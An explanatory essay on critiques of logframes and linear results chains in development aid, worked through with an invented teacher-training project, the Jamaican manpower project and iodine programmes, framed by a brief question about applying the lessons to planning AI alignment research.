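# Critiques of logframes and linear results chains in development aid, and whether they apply to alignment research

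## What a results chain and a logframe are

Aid agencies plan and judge many of their projects with a logical framework, or logframe, a table that sets out step by step how a project's spending should lead to benefits for people. For five decades critics have said that logframes make plans hard to change, create paperwork, reward whatever is easy to count and oversimplify cause and effect. People can draw a similar chain for AI alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the aims and keep to the limits that people intend), from a finding, to its adoption by developers, to safer systems. The question is which of the problems seen in aid recur when people plan or judge alignment research this way.

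A results chain is a sequence of up to five levels. Inputs are the resources, activities are the work, and outputs are what the project delivers. The purpose is the change in the people the project serves, and the goal is the wider benefit to which that change should contribute. Many agencies now call these last two "outcome" and "impact". A logframe puts the chain in its first column. For each level, it adds an indicator (what to measure), a target (the planned amount of it), a source of data, and the assumptions, which are conditions outside the project's control that must hold for one level to lead to the next.

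### A teacher-training project

In an invented district, only 30% of third-grade pupils can read a short paragraph and answer questions about it. A donor agrees to pay for a course that teaches early-grade teachers a new kind of reading lesson with five set steps. The logframe might look like this.

| Level | Plan | Indicator and target | Source of data | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Children in the district read better | Share of third-grade pupils who can read a short paragraph and answer questions about it: from 30% in 2027 to 45% by December 2030 | Reading test of 2,000 pupils in 2027 and again in 2030 | For the gain to last: the education ministry keeps a daily reading lesson in the timetable |
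| Purpose | Teachers use the new methods in class | Share of trained teachers who carry out at least four of the five lesson steps correctly: 70% by June 2029 | Unannounced visits to 200 classrooms | Pupils come to school regularly; they understand the language of the lessons; classes have books |
| Outputs | 1,000 teachers trained | Teachers who finish the course and pass a practice lesson: 1,000 by December 2028 | Attendance registers and marks | Trained teachers stay in early-grade classes in the district; head teachers allow the new lessons |
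| Activities | Write the course and run it for groups of 25 teachers | Two-week courses held: 40 by December 2028 | Project reports | Schools release their teachers for two weeks |
| Inputs | $800,000, 20 trainers, printed manuals | Money and staff time spent, against the budget | Project accounts | The ministry approves the course; the money arrives on time |

A logframe reads from the bottom up. INTRAC's *The logical framework* (2015), a guide from a British charity that trains aid organisations, summarises each step as "if, and, then". If 1,000 teachers finish the course, and they stay in early-grade classes, and their head teachers allow the new lessons, then the new methods should appear in class. If the methods appear in class, and the pupils turn up, follow the language and have books, then reading scores should rise. The "and" clauses are the assumptions, which sit in the same row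 as the "if".

*The Logical Framework* (1979), a manual from Practical Concepts Incorporated, the consulting firm that developed the method, states a fairly strict version of this rule. The results at each level, together with the assumptions at that level, must be sufficient to achieve the next. The exception is the top link, where the purpose is expected only to "contribute" to the goal, because other projects may also be needed. The firm also expected uncertainty to increase at higher levels, and it divided responsibility accordingly. A manager who fails to produce the outputs has to show why. For the purpose, the manager need only do what a reasonable person would do to achieve it. The manager of the district project is therefore responsible for getting 1,000 teachers trained and for making a reasonable effort to change how they teach, but does not have to guarantee that change.

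Practical Concepts Incorporated wanted planners to test each entry in the assumptions column before relying on it. Its example is a rice project that assumes adequate rainfall. The planners have to specify how much rain is adequate and in which months, then check the records. If the rain fell short in eight of the last twenty years, the assumption is a bad one, and they can add irrigation, find another project to provide it, lower the target or give the project up. Similarly, if staff records for the district project showed that a third of early-grade teachers move to other posts every year, the assumption "trained teachers stay" would be false, and the planners would need either more trainees or an agreement with the ministry about transfers. Superiors who approved the table also accepted that its assumptions were outside the manager's control, so they could not fairly blame the manager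 alone when one of them failed.

Specialists call the levels and the conditions that link them the vertical logic of the table. The horizontal logic links each level to the indicators that measure it. Gasper (2000) uses these terms in *Logical Frameworks*, a long critical study of the method, and most of the later criticism concerns either the vertical or the horizontal logic.

For the horizontal half, Practical Concepts Incorporated told planners to name an indicator, then add a quantity, a quality and a date. "Teachers use the new methods" becomes "70% of the trained teachers do at least four of the five steps correctly by June 2029". Without those additions, one teacher using the methods in one classroom would count as success. The firm also held that an indicator for one level cannot double as proof of the next. Its manual warns that staff often claim a finished school building and trained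 teachers demonstrate better education, when these demonstrate only outputs. In the district project, a register with 1,000 names is good evidence that the course took place, but not evidence of what children can read. The firm listed this mistake among the most common weaknesses in logframes in 1979, well before most of the critiques were published.

The boundaries between levels are partly a matter of convention. The European Commission's *Checklist for assessing the quality of the Logframe Matrix* (2025) would require planners to reword the district's output, because training is something the project does, while the output is the improved ability of the people who attended. The Commission also has planners delete any assumption in the top row, because the table has no higher result for it to lead to. Practical Concepts Incorporated used the top row's assumptions cell for conditions on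 the project's long-term value, as the table above does.

### Where the table came from

In 1969 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) hired consultants to find out what was wrong with the way it evaluated projects. By Practical Concepts Incorporated's account, they found three problems. Plans were too vague to compare with what had happened. Managers justified projects by their final benefits but would not accept responsibility for those benefits, because too much lay outside their control. Evaluators lacked clear targets and relied on their own ideas of good and bad, so evaluations turned into quarrels. The logframe, designed mainly by Leon Rosenberg and Lawrence Posner, was meant to fix these problems. Gasper dates the first matrix to 1969-70 and places the work at another firm, Fry Associates, before it moved to Practical Concepts Incorporated. The first matrix had four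 rows and four columns, with activities and inputs sharing the bottom row.

The logframe spread quickly inside USAID and more slowly outside. *The Logical Framework* (MacArthur 1993), a review of the literature up to then, reports that USAID required logframes for technical assistance projects from 1971 and for all foreign assistance projects from 1974. Canada's aid agency tested the logframe in 1974 and adopted it the next year. Britain followed in the mid-1980s. The World Bank resisted for a long time because it saw the logframe as a recipe, but by Gasper's account both the Bank and the Swedish agency Sida had given in by the mid-1990s. Gasper found that by 2000 nearly all aid funders used logframes and most required them from the organisations they funded.

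Writers disagree about whether the method began in the military. *The use and abuse of the logical framework approach* (Bakewell and Garbutt, 2005), a review for Sida of how charities use the tool, traces it to a US military planning approach that NASA adapted and USAID then adopted. INTRAC gives the same account, but Garbutt is an author there too, so it is not an independent source. Practical Concepts Incorporated made a weaker claim in a footnote, crediting science and experience from managing complex programmes such as the early satellite launches and the Polaris submarine. Gasper likewise writes of roots in engineering, military and business work. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the statistics on aid, points to management by objectives, a business practice of the 1950s and 1960s in which managers set measurable aims and judge performance against them. The ideas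 probably came in part from military and space projects, while the table itself was new in 1969-70. INTRAC names no earlier military or NASA version of the table.

The German agency GTZ made the biggest change. Its staff had seen that a blank matrix gives little help to the person filling it in. In 1983 GTZ introduced a workshop method called ZOPP, from the German for objectives-oriented project planning, which became compulsory there in 1986. In the workshop, the people with a stake in a problem meet under an outside moderator, who writes their comments where everyone can see them. They agree on a core problem and draw its causes and effects as a tree. They then turn each problem into the matching objective, choose one branch to act on, and only then fill in the matrix.

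In the invented district, the core problem might be that children read badly, with rote teaching, missing books and poor attendance as causes. The group picks teaching as its branch and moves books and attendance to the assumptions column. If it concludes that one of those outside conditions is bound to fail (a "killer factor"), it should redesign the project or drop it. Norway, Denmark and the European Community had all adopted versions of ZOPP by the early 1990s. Because the analysis should come before the table, many people distinguish the logframe, which is the table, from the logical framework approach, which is the whole process of analysis. Bakewell and Garbutt found organisations that had either one without the other.

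### The case its adopters made

Basil Cracknell and J. Rednall made the case for logframes in a 1986 study to advise the British aid ministry on whether to adopt them. According to Gasper's summary, they had talked to many of the agencies that used logframes and saw three attractions.

One argument for the logframe was that it gave an overview of a project. Officials had been used to finding a project's aims scattered through long documents, so a single page with the aims, the conditions around them and the plan for measuring them helped busy senior people and newcomers. Cracknell and Rednall also thought that principles of analysis had little lasting effect unless an agency built them into a compulsory routine, and a form with clear boxes is easy to make compulsory. Cost-benefit analysis had caught on partly because it, too, comes with fairly clear instructions. Finally, they argued that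 although purposes and goals are hard to measure, and harder in some projects than in others, existing practice left so much room for improvement that some measurement was better than none.

In the existing practice MacArthur describes, planners would propose a road or a crop scheme and stop at the output, as though its use were obvious. But a plan to grow more wheat could be any of several projects, depending on its purpose. If the purpose is to raise the incomes of small farmers, the project should work with small farmers. If it is to feed the cities fast, large farms may do better, and if it is to save on imports, the planners want methods that need little foreign currency. A planner who has to write down a purpose and a goal finds out early which project is intended. This seems to be the strongest argument for the vertical logic, and it holds even if nobody ever measures an indicator.

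There is some evidence that the overview was useful in practice. Cracknell looked at the first year of British use and found that the table had been useful to the committee that vetted projects, because it set out the reasoning, the measures and the main risks concisely. But this evidence came from inside the ministry and concerned the ministry's own convenience. Gasper notes that although the consultations for the 1986 study were unusually wide, they included no recipients of aid, and that the study's case rested largely on the needs of higher managers.

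The logframe's adopters made modest claims for it. According to USAID's 1980 training material, quoted by MacArthur, a logframe only makes explicit the project "as conceived by the project's designers". It does not ensure that the project is the best means to its goal, and it gives no guidance on who gains or on harm to the environment. Cracknell and Rednall warned that the tool helps only if trained, thoughtful people use it to shape a project from the start. Cracknell later wrote that if staff merely fill in the form at the end, "it would be better discarded altogether". Gasper names three kinds of logframe that result from ignoring this warning: the logic-less frame, whose steps do not follow from one another; the lack-frame, which omits vital matters; and the lock-frame, which nobody ever revises.

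### Who requires logframes now

The *Programme Operating Framework* (2026), the current rulebook of the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), requires staff to review every programme at least once a year and again after it ends, using "an agreed results framework or logframe" (Rule 19), with exemptions for short programmes and lighter forms for small ones. A results framework developed from the logframe but is looser, and it can cover a whole portfolio as well as a single project. Rule 18 also requires a theory of change (an account of how and why the work should lead to the change, with its assumptions stated) and requires staff to update the logframe as necessary. If a programme keeps missing its output targets, it has to go through formal improvement measures, after which officials decide whether to continue, restructure or close it.

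The European Commission is more prescriptive. Its 2025 checklist has 22 questions, which it describes as minimum requirements. The matrix now has eight columns, including separate ones for the unit of measure, the starting value and the target, and activities have moved to their own table. Every logframe needs at least one output, one outcome and one impact, every result needs an indicator, and every starting value and target needs a year. The Commission's *Checklist for assessing the quality of the Logframe Matrix of FPI interventions*, for the service that runs the EU's foreign-policy projects, also fixes some indicators in advance. For example, most projects outside crisis response must count the people who benefit directly. A Commission guide for organisations that receive its grants for work abroad lists the logframe among the annexes that form an integral part of the contract.

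Smaller donors have stayed closer to the original logframe. *Logical Framework for the Action* (2024), a template from the Belgian aid agency Enabel, has the original four columns plus one for targets. The OECD reports that 97% of government and multilateral donors extensively use results frameworks, but this figure includes looser frameworks derived from the logframe, so it overstates use of the logframe itself.

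The United States closed USAID, the agency where the logframe began, in 2025, but this seems to have had little effect on logframes elsewhere. Other donors had long since included the logframe in their own rules, and the British rulebook, dated April 2026, still does. USAID's own policy on the logframe had changed over the years. *Project management standards of governmental development agencies* (Landoni and Corti, 2010) found that USAID left it out of its 2004 guidelines and brought it back in 2008 only as an option. By December 2012, *The Logical Framework*, a USAID technical note for staff, again ranked it among the principal tools for designing projects.

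## Steps that do not follow from one another

In *Evaluating the "Logical Framework Approach"*, Gasper (1999) draws on past experience to warn of the "logic-less frame", in which reaching one level gives little reason to expect the next. Richard Hummelbrunner, an Austrian evaluator, describes the usual cause in FASID's *Beyond Logframe* (2010), a collection from a Japanese foundation that trains aid staff. A donor insists on a logframe for a project that already exists, and someone invents a table to fit it. Gasper thinks the tool's name makes matters worse, because the word "logical" can make users lazy and too trusting.

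### What a link means

A link between two levels means only that the lower one, together with its assumptions, is sufficient for the upper one. The upper level might still come about another way. In the teacher-training project, for example, the ministry could print the five lesson steps in the teachers' handbook, and some teachers might learn them without any course.

But users often read the link as necessary too. They may assume that the lower level is the only route to the upper one, or that every assumption is indispensable when some are merely helpful. Gasper thinks both readings are often wrong. USAID material encouraged them. A USAID design note prints a 1976 figure from Herbert Turner, a former head of the agency's programme design and evaluation division, in which outputs and assumptions together are the "necessary and sufficient conditions for the project purpose to be attained".

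The mistake leads to bad decisions. Suppose that in 2029 the classroom visits find only 40% of trained teachers using the methods. An evaluator who thinks the purpose is necessary for the goal might cancel the 2030 reading test, believing that scores cannot have risen. But scores may well have risen because of new books or a radio course, or because 40% was enough to help. Treating every assumption as indispensable also makes projects larger than they need to be. A planner who thinks pupils cannot learn without more books will add a book component, then perhaps an attendance component, and so on.

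Even the correct reading is rather crude. Economists describe production with functions that give the output for any combination of inputs, and Gasper points out that any of these is richer than a logframe. The district's table links a target of 1,000 teachers to targets of 70% using the methods and 45% of pupils reading. It doesn't show what happens to reading if 800 teachers finish the course, or whether the last 200 are worth their cost.

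### Common errors

One common error is to write two levels that restate each other. Gasper found that the purpose was often just a "semantic umbrella" over the outputs, sometimes with the word "system" in it. The district's planners might put "1,000 teachers trained" as the output and "a working system of teacher training" as the purpose. A planner can test for this by asking whether the lower level could happen without the upper one. Here it hardly could, so the link predicts nothing and the assumptions beside it are redundant. Gasper gives an example, used by British aid officials, of a project whose objective is to send three fisheries experts to a country to promote fishery development. The experts are inputs, their work is the activity, and fishery development is the purpose, but the objective presents all three as one thing.

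Wording can also make success true by definition. In 1998 Sida published an example meant to show good evaluation practice. Its objectives used "better", "improved" or "effective" where, Gasper argues, they should have used "changed". The planners had assumed that the changes were improvements in that place, which an evaluation should have tested. If the district's purpose were "teachers use improved methods", every teacher who followed the five steps would count as a success, even if pupils learned less than from the old lessons. "Teachers use the new methods" avoids this, and the reading test can then show whether the methods are any good. Gasper believes clearer thinking can correct the error, but considers it serious where the donor is much more powerful than the recipient. A recipient who doubts that the donor's method is an improvement has to dispute the wording of the plan.

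Jamming, a term from USAID, means squeezing a long causal chain into too few levels, so that the real links are left out. The classic logframe table has four levels, two inside the project and two beyond it, and planners tended to put a broad aim, such as national welfare, at the top. The planners of a USAID-funded manpower planning project in Jamaica measured its goal by national rates of unemployment and underemployment. For the project to affect those rates, officials would have to act on the plans, colleges change their courses, and graduates find jobs that others would not have filled anyway, all on a large enough scale to show up in national figures. Any of these steps could fail. Because each assumption is attached to a particular link, a planner who leaves out a step will probably leave out its assumptions as well.

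The assumptions are often an afterthought. They sit in the last column, which Gasper says most users reach tired, after a long struggle with indicators. There they often wrote "proper implementation", restated the project's own hypothesis ("if the inputs are provided, this will lead to the outputs"), or wrote nothing. In the district, "teachers apply what they learned" would be an entry of this kind, because it only repeats the purpose. By contrast, planners can check "trained teachers stay in early-grade classes" against staff records. One respondent to Bakewell and Garbutt's enquiries called this column the most important part of the matrix, but said that risks are "almost always poorly analysed". Armstrong, drawing on experience as a consultant, adds in *SIDA's LFA Papers* that the assumptions sometimes disappear altogether when agencies change their results frameworks.

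The assumptions column is probably neglected less because of its position than because people have reasons to avoid it. Bakewell and Garbutt suggest that a detailed account of the risks may put donors off, and that close study of the assumptions could undermine almost any logframe, and with it the chance of funding. On Gasper's account, officials have reasons to avoid the subject at every stage. They are in a hurry to move money during design, doubts threaten the timetable at approval, and by the time of a review people have a stake in the project's survival. Gasper also points out that the column dates from American engineering and management of the late 1960s, where planners could expect broadly favourable conditions and had only a few exceptions to list. In a country with a shrinking economy and few trained staff, an honest list might overwhelm the table.

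There is some evidence that these faults were widespread, but no good measure of how widespread. Gasper cites M. Hageboeck's 1983 account of evaluation at USAID, which recorded both jamming and overly casual treatment of assumptions. MacArthur reports that an internal USAID review of 263 project evaluations in 1984 found many cases where the assumptions had become irrelevant after a few years and nobody had changed them.

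### The arithmetic of a chain

The teacher-training project has four links: from inputs to activities, from activities to outputs, from outputs to purpose, and from purpose to goal. Suppose each has an 80% chance of holding, and that they are independent, so that knowing whether one held gives no information about the others. The chance that all four hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41,

or about 41%. A committee that looks at the links one at a time will find each of them likely, and yet the project will more often miss its goal than reach it by this route. For the whole chain to have an 80% chance, each link would need about 95%.

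The 80% figure for each link may be too high. The link from purpose to goal has three assumptions, about attendance, language and books. If these are independent, each needs a chance of about 93% for all three to hold 80% of the time, and that assumes the reading method itself works.

Jamming several steps into one row can make a chain look more likely to succeed than it is. If the top link is really three steps, each 80% likely, the chain has six links and about a 26% chance of success. A planner who treats those three steps as a single link that is 80% likely will calculate 41%.

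Real links are seldom independent. Suppose every link depends heavily on whether the education ministry supports the project, and there is a 75% chance that it does. Each link has a 95% chance of holding with the ministry's support and a 35% chance without it. Each link still holds 80% of the time overall, but the chance that all four hold rises from 41%, the figure for independent links, to about 61%, because the failures tend to occur together. If the links all hold or all fail together, the chance is 80%. If the failures never coincide, so that each one ruins a different attempt, it falls to 20%. An 80% chance per link is therefore compatible with an overall chance anywhere from 20% to 80%. The planners should ask what the links have in common, and in this example they would do better to secure the ministry's support than to improve any single link.

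Adding a second route to the goal also improves the odds. Suppose a separate scheme of reading clubs has an independent 41% chance of bringing scores up to the target. The chance that either the clubs or the teacher training succeeds, or both do, is 1 − (0.59 × 0.59), or about 65%. Backing up a single link helps less. If coaches who visit schools would give a second, independent 80% chance of getting teachers to use the methods, that link rises to 96% and the whole chain to about 49%. Either gain shrinks if the backup depends on the same ministry. Once a second route exists, evaluators can no longer treat reaching the goal as proof that the first one worked.

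These calculations treat each link as either holding or failing, which can understate a project's benefits. If 60% of trained teachers use the methods instead of the targeted 70%, pupils may still gain something. The 41% is the chance of meeting the targets at every level, not an estimate of how much good the project does.

In 1987 R. R. Solem reviewed USAID's experience with the logframe, partly by interviewing the agency's evaluation officers. According to Gasper, Solem found that designs that seemed to have dealt adequately with the links fell short "in the vast majority of circumstances", because one failed link is enough to make a design fall short. Solem wanted the agency to keep reviewing the assumptions and adjusting its plans, and remarked that this was logical but not common practice.

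"The vast majority" is an insider's judgement, not a failure rate, but it is roughly the pattern to expect even when each link is fairly reliable. If chains have four independent links that each hold 80% of the time, about 59% of chains fail somewhere, and about seven in ten of those fail at exactly one link. Solem's finding therefore does not show that the tables were especially bad. It counts more clearly against treating an approved table as a forecast. Gasper quotes a better starting point from the evaluation specialist G. Coleman, who advised planners to assume that everything that can go wrong will go wrong.

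### Tables written after the project

Often nobody used the table to think about the project before deciding on it, although all of this assumes that someone did. In 1994, about eight years after Britain's aid ministry adopted the logframe, an official named V. Heard wrote that the ministry had introduced the system "by edict" and had not realised its benefits. According to Heard, staff were not planning with the logframe, which had become "a set of boxes filled in, usually at the last minute, to secure funding". Gasper adds that illogical matrices were prevalent as a result, and that the ministry launched a large effort to improve them. Heard's account deserves some weight because ministries usually have little to gain from criticising their own compulsory procedures.

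Hummelbrunner saw something similar as a consultant and manager on projects under PHARE, the European Union's aid programme for Central and Eastern Europe in the 1990s. Foreign experts often added logframes to projects retrospectively, with little involvement from local people. When documents had to be ready quickly, the people preparing them treated outside conditions as almost irrelevant. Bakewell and Garbutt also found charities that planned in their own way and then rewrote the plans in each donor's preferred format. One had involved other interested groups less directly to avoid showing donors too much internal detail.

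When the table is written late, nobody can use it to find a weak link in time to act on it. Writing it late also encourages the errors above. Someone who already has a training course, and needs a purpose to put above it in the table, will easily arrive at "improved training system". The official who reads the table may then mistake a neat summary for evidence that somebody tested the reasoning. The project itself may still be good, since its planners may have thought carefully about cause and effect and recorded their reasoning elsewhere.

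### What better tables can repair

Defenders of the logframe can fairly reply that fixes for much of this have long existed. USAID's *Logical Framework Modifications Based on Experience*, which Gasper dates to 1973, describes the links as hypotheses and offers variations on the standard table, including an extra column for explaining and assessing the assumptions. MacArthur lists two optional rows from the same period, one between inputs and outputs and one between purpose and goal. USAID's 1980 training volume encouraged field staff to use such variations where they suited the project, though most early users kept to four rows and four columns.

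Adding rows to the table addresses jamming. The district's planners could add "teachers try the new lesson within a term of the course" below the purpose, and then ask what might stop a teacher who has tried it from carrying on. The extra row makes the doubtful step visible, though it doesn't make the project more likely to succeed. For a large programme, planners can link several tables, so that the purpose of a smaller project becomes an output of the programme above it. Gasper thinks jamming can be solved if users treat the four-row table as a prototype to adapt. GTZ adapted it in 1997 by splitting the goal into two levels and defining the purpose as people's use of what the project delivers. This definition also makes it harder to write a purpose that merely restates the outputs.

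Gasper suggests putting assumptions in the first column, the chain in the middle and the indicators on the right, so that planners consider outside conditions while they are still fresh. But Gasper expects more from giving a motivated group the job of checking the assumptions. In the 1990s, social planners at or working with the British ministry used the assumptions column to officially raise questions that engineers and economists had previously been able to dismiss. Staff at the same ministry had been filling in boxes at the last minute, so the table could evidently be useful there once somebody had a reason to use it.

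Bakewell and Garbutt warn that adding rows to repair the logframe complicates a method that many people already find bewildering. But abandoning the matrix is not obviously better. One organisation dropped it but kept the levels, indicators and risks. It found that its partners could then more easily write proposals in which the links between levels did not work, so the matrix had apparently helped prevent this.

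Even a well-made table can have some faults. Whatever the layout, an organisation that is candid about weak assumptions can still lose its grant, and a better layout cannot help if someone fills in the table after the decision. The links also remain crude when rows are added, because each one still joins a single set of targets to another without showing what doing a little more or less would achieve. The table still leaves out the routes that the planners rejected. If printing the lesson steps in the teachers' handbook would achieve half as much as the course for a tenth of the money, the district's logframe would not show this, however many rows it had. Gasper would excuse all these faults in a quick sketch, but not in a table that serves as the project's binding contract.

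## What a single chain leaves out

A logframe with sound links can still mislead, because it leaves out whatever does not lie on the chain. Gasper calls a logframe that omits vital matters a "lack-frame". A matter can fairly be called vital if knowing about it would change someone's judgment of the project. Gasper's criticisms cover four kinds of omission: unintended effects, aims beyond the single purpose and goal, loops and alternative routes, and the influence of other people and events on the indicators.

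### Effects outside the plan

Suppose the new reading lesson in the invented district takes forty minutes a day, and teachers make time for it by cutting arithmetic. By 2030, reading has reached its 45% target, but pupils have got worse at arithmetic. The project has met every target in its logframe, which has no row for arithmetic, so an evaluator who works through the table will report a success.

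Gasper calls this tunnel vision, where "look at X" turns into "look only at X". In its most important form, evaluators ignore all effects except those on the stated objectives. They may also ignore parts of an objective that the indicator doesn't cover, or planners may play down an objective because it doesn't suit the required kind of indicator. For example, rebuilding trust can be central to a project after a war, but conventional indicators measure it badly. All this can happen through inattention, before anyone has a financial reason to manipulate an indicator.

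In the 1999 paper, Gasper argued that a focus on intended effects, reached by intended routes, makes the logframe "a very limiting tool in evaluation". Looking only for intended effects hides the damage to arithmetic, and looking only at intended routes can hide benefits that the project produced in other ways. Suppose few teachers adopt the five steps, but they meet on the course and start lending each other books. Reading improves, even though the classroom visits show that the project missed its purpose. An evaluator who sticks to the table will conclude that the gain came from elsewhere, and the donor will pay for the five steps again in the next district when it should pay for books.

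By 2000 some manuals had added questions about negative effects to their checklists. These questions should help with foreseeable harms, such as the trouble with arithmetic, which a head teacher could probably have predicted. They help less with surprises. Finding those requires asking teachers and parents what has changed without first telling them what the project was meant to change. The same gap matters for alignment research, which can also have side effects.

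### More than one aim

The classic rule allows a project one purpose and one goal. MacArthur defends it by arguing that designers and managers need to know from the start which objective comes first. The rule also spares them from weighing unlike aims against each other. Gasper objects that the rule treats a project like an academic paper, with one author, one audience and a short time to have an influence.

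Many projects try to deliver something soon and also to build an organisation that can deliver it later. In the district, foreign trainers might quickly train 1,000 teachers. Teaching the ministry's staff to run the course would take longer, but the district could then continue the training without the donor. If the only purpose is what teachers do in class by June 2029, the foreign trainers look better. Planners could add a second purpose for the ministry's capacity and accept that the two will sometimes conflict. Gasper thinks such projects become less effective when planners drop the longer-term work to simplify the design.

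Other aims concern how people do the work. In 1986, R. Hoksbergen criticised USAID's evaluations, many of which were based on logframes, for separating means from ends so sharply that they downgraded "process values", such as participation as an aim in its own right. If parents help to plan the lessons only because this improves attendance, a planner who finds a cheaper way to improve attendance can stop consulting them. Someone who thinks parents are entitled to a say will object even if the reading scores stay the same. This objection is hard to express in a logframe, where each row below the goal is included because it leads to the row above.

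An indicator can at least keep participation from being overlooked. One project for craftspeople set a target that the craftspeople propose at least 60% of its support activities. Such a target is probably worth setting, though it leaves open whether participation is valued for its own sake or for its results.

### Loops and other routes

Planners usually simplify a problem when they draw it as a tree of causes and effects. Gasper says nearly every such tree is really a web, because causes cross over and feed back on one another. In the district, poor attendance holds back reading, but children who cannot read may also stop coming to school. The planners still listed attendance as an assumption.

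Suppose better teaching directly raises the share of pupils who can read by 10 percentage points, and each point gained improves attendance enough to add another 0.3 of a point. The total gain is

10 + 3 + 0.9 + … = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.3) ≈ 14.3 points.

A one-way chain predicts 10 points. The project also caused the other 4.3, but they look like the result of an assumption that happened to hold. The loop can also run in reverse, if bad lessons drive pupils away and the smaller classes then read even worse. The table also has no time axis, so it cannot show that later rounds of the loop may take years.

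The matrix also omits the routes that planners rejected. Gasper thinks skilled users can work around many of the logframe's faults, but that fully addressing its neglect of alternatives and process values requires going beyond the format.

### Gross and net change

Even when an indicator measures the right thing, people and events outside the project also affect it. The gross change in the indicator is its value after the project minus its value before. The net effect is its value after the project minus the value it would have had at that date without the project.

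If the reading rate in the district rises from 30% to 45%, the gross change is 15 points. If new textbooks and a growing economy would have raised it to 41% anyway, the project's net effect is 4 points. If instead a drought would have cut the rate to 22% and the project keeps it at 30%, the gross change is zero but the net effect is 8 points, twice as large as in the first case.

The net effect matters more wherever other influences are strong. Nobody can observe what would have happened in the district without the project, so evaluators have to estimate that, usually from similar places or people the project did not reach. Gasper found that logframes often listed national or sector-wide figures of little relevance. Projects then claimed credit for gains that had other causes and blamed outside factors when the figures were poor.

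Gross change tends to be a better estimate of net effect when the levels of the chain are close together. Few outside events would lead teachers to use these five lesson steps, so for that indicator the two are probably close. For reading scores they can differ a lot, and for national income they may be almost unrelated.

### Outside factors in the Jamaican project

The Jamaican manpower planning project used national unemployment as a measure of its goal, but the gross change in unemployment can differ greatly from the project's net effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the labour force is one million and the project gets 3,000 people into work who would otherwise have been unemployed. That lowers the unemployment rate by 0.3 percentage points. If a recession destroys 20,000 jobs in the same period, the rate still rises by 1.7 points.

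Gasper uses this project to distinguish three kinds of outside factor. Some are separable, meaning that their influence adds to the project's or subtracts from it. Demand for workers at home and abroad would be separable if the project helped as many people in a slump as in a boom. Evaluators could then screen it out. Gasper suggests tracer studies, which follow the people a project has dealt with and compare their employment with that of similar people outside the project. If 60% of the project's group have jobs a year later, against 50% of the comparison group, the 10-point difference is an estimate of the project's net effect, since both groups faced the same economy.

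Other factors are necessary for the project to achieve anything. The Jamaican project could lower unemployment only if employers were not hostile to it and other forces did not fix the number of jobs. If the number were fixed, everyone the project placed would take a job from somebody else. The tracer study could still show 60% against 50%, partly because the comparison group had lost out on jobs, but national unemployment would not change. Evaluators would have to check these assumptions separately.

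The third kind of factor interacts with the project and changes how much it achieves, without being indispensable. Gasper's example is the commitment of key officials and leaders outside the project. Suppose these are the numbers of extra people in work:

| | Officials indifferent | Officials committed |
|---|---|---|
| No project | 0 | 500 |
| Project | 1,000 | 3,000 |

With both the project and committed officials, 3,000 more people have jobs. Without the project the figure would be 500, so the project's staff can claim 2,500. Without the officials' commitment it would be 1,000, so the officials can claim 2,000. Their claims add up to 4,500 jobs, more than the actual 3,000, because 1,500 of the jobs depend on both and both sides have counted them. An accountant could split those 1,500 evenly, but the split would be a convention and wouldn't show who caused what.

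Where officials are committed, the project still has a net effect of 2,500 jobs, which a good comparison could in principle detect. But a donor who copies the project in a country with indifferent officials should expect 1,000, so an evaluator who reports 2,500 has to report the officials' commitment too. Gasper argues that standard logframe practice has dealt only with separable and necessary factors, and that interacting factors undermine its reasoning about indicators even if planners list them as assumptions. Wiggins and Shields proposed a layout in 1995 with one column for factors the project can influence but not control and another for factors it cannot influence at all. The officials' commitment would go in the first column, which would at least give planners a reason to try to win them over.

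### Iodine, where a simple chain is nearly enough

Some projects need far less than this. Severe iodine deficiency in pregnancy can cause cretinism, a lifelong condition that can include intellectual disability, deafness and stunted growth. Gasper takes up P. Garner's 1997 argument in *The Lancet* that if trials in one district have shown that giving women iodine reduces cretinism and child deaths where deficiency is common, a programme in another such district need only check whether women get the iodine. It need not measure child deaths, which have so many causes that isolating iodine's effect would be nearly impossible. Gasper accepts this because medical treatments usually depend less on their setting than, say, policing methods do.

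The trials support the main link. *Consequences of Severe Iodine Deficiency in Pregnancy* (Toloza, Motahari and Maraka, 2020) reviews studies in Papua New Guinea and Zaire in which iodized oil cut the risk of cretinism at age four to about 27% of the risk without it. The margin of error is wide, from 12% to 60%, but even the upper end would be a large reduction in risk. Timing also mattered in western China, where 2% of children had moderate or severe neurological abnormalities when their mothers received iodine in the first or second trimester, against 9% when it came in the third or after birth. A coverage indicator should therefore count the women reached before the third trimester, since a count of all doses would include many that came too late.

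Where iodine deficiency is mild to moderate, a planner also cannot assume that the settled result from Papua New Guinea applies. *Optimal Assessment and Quantification of Iodine Nutrition in Pregnancy and Lactation* (Eastman, Ma and Li, 2019) reports that good trial evidence is lacking for this level of deficiency. A review of 11 trials with more than 2,700 women in such settings found no difference in birth weight or thyroid function.

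Programs that iodize salt for a whole population also need to check for excess iodine, because some people may get too much. Delange, de Benoist and Alnwick (1999), in *Risks of iodine-induced hyperthyroidism after correction of iodine deficiency by iodized salt*, studied seven African countries and found that iodized salt had ended the deficiency in every area they examined. But in Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of Congo, its recent introduction had also led to cases of overactive thyroid, some possibly lethal, which a coverage figure would not have shown. They attribute the excess iodine mostly to poor monitoring.

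Low coverage can mislead too. In Djibouti only 1.6% of salt samples had enough iodine, but *Global perspectives in endocrinology* (Zimmermann and Andersson, 2021) reports that schoolchildren there were getting too much iodine from groundwater. An official who saw only the coverage figure would think the programme was failing and order more iodized salt.

Checking people's iodine intake costs little compared with measuring cretinism or child deaths. More than 90% of the iodine people swallow leaves in their urine within two days, so programmes test urine samples from a cross-section of the population. In Brazil, tests in 2000 showed that heavily iodized salt had pushed schoolchildren's median level to 360 micrograms per litre, above the limit of 300, although goitre had fallen from 24% to 1.4%. Brazil later lowered the amount of iodine in its salt. Garner's argument, which concerned supplements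 for women in badly deficient areas, still largely holds. A short chain is good enough under three conditions, none of which the reading project meets: trials have established its main link, the effect depends little on the setting, and somebody checks for the known side effect.

### When the omissions matter

A logframe is a one-page summary, so it leaves most things out. MacArthur defended it on these grounds, writing that critics who list its "disadvantages" want attributes it "was never intended to possess". Bakewell and Garbutt found that managers with many projects liked having something to simplify them, while those closer to the work were less convinced, though the interviews reached only headquarters staff.

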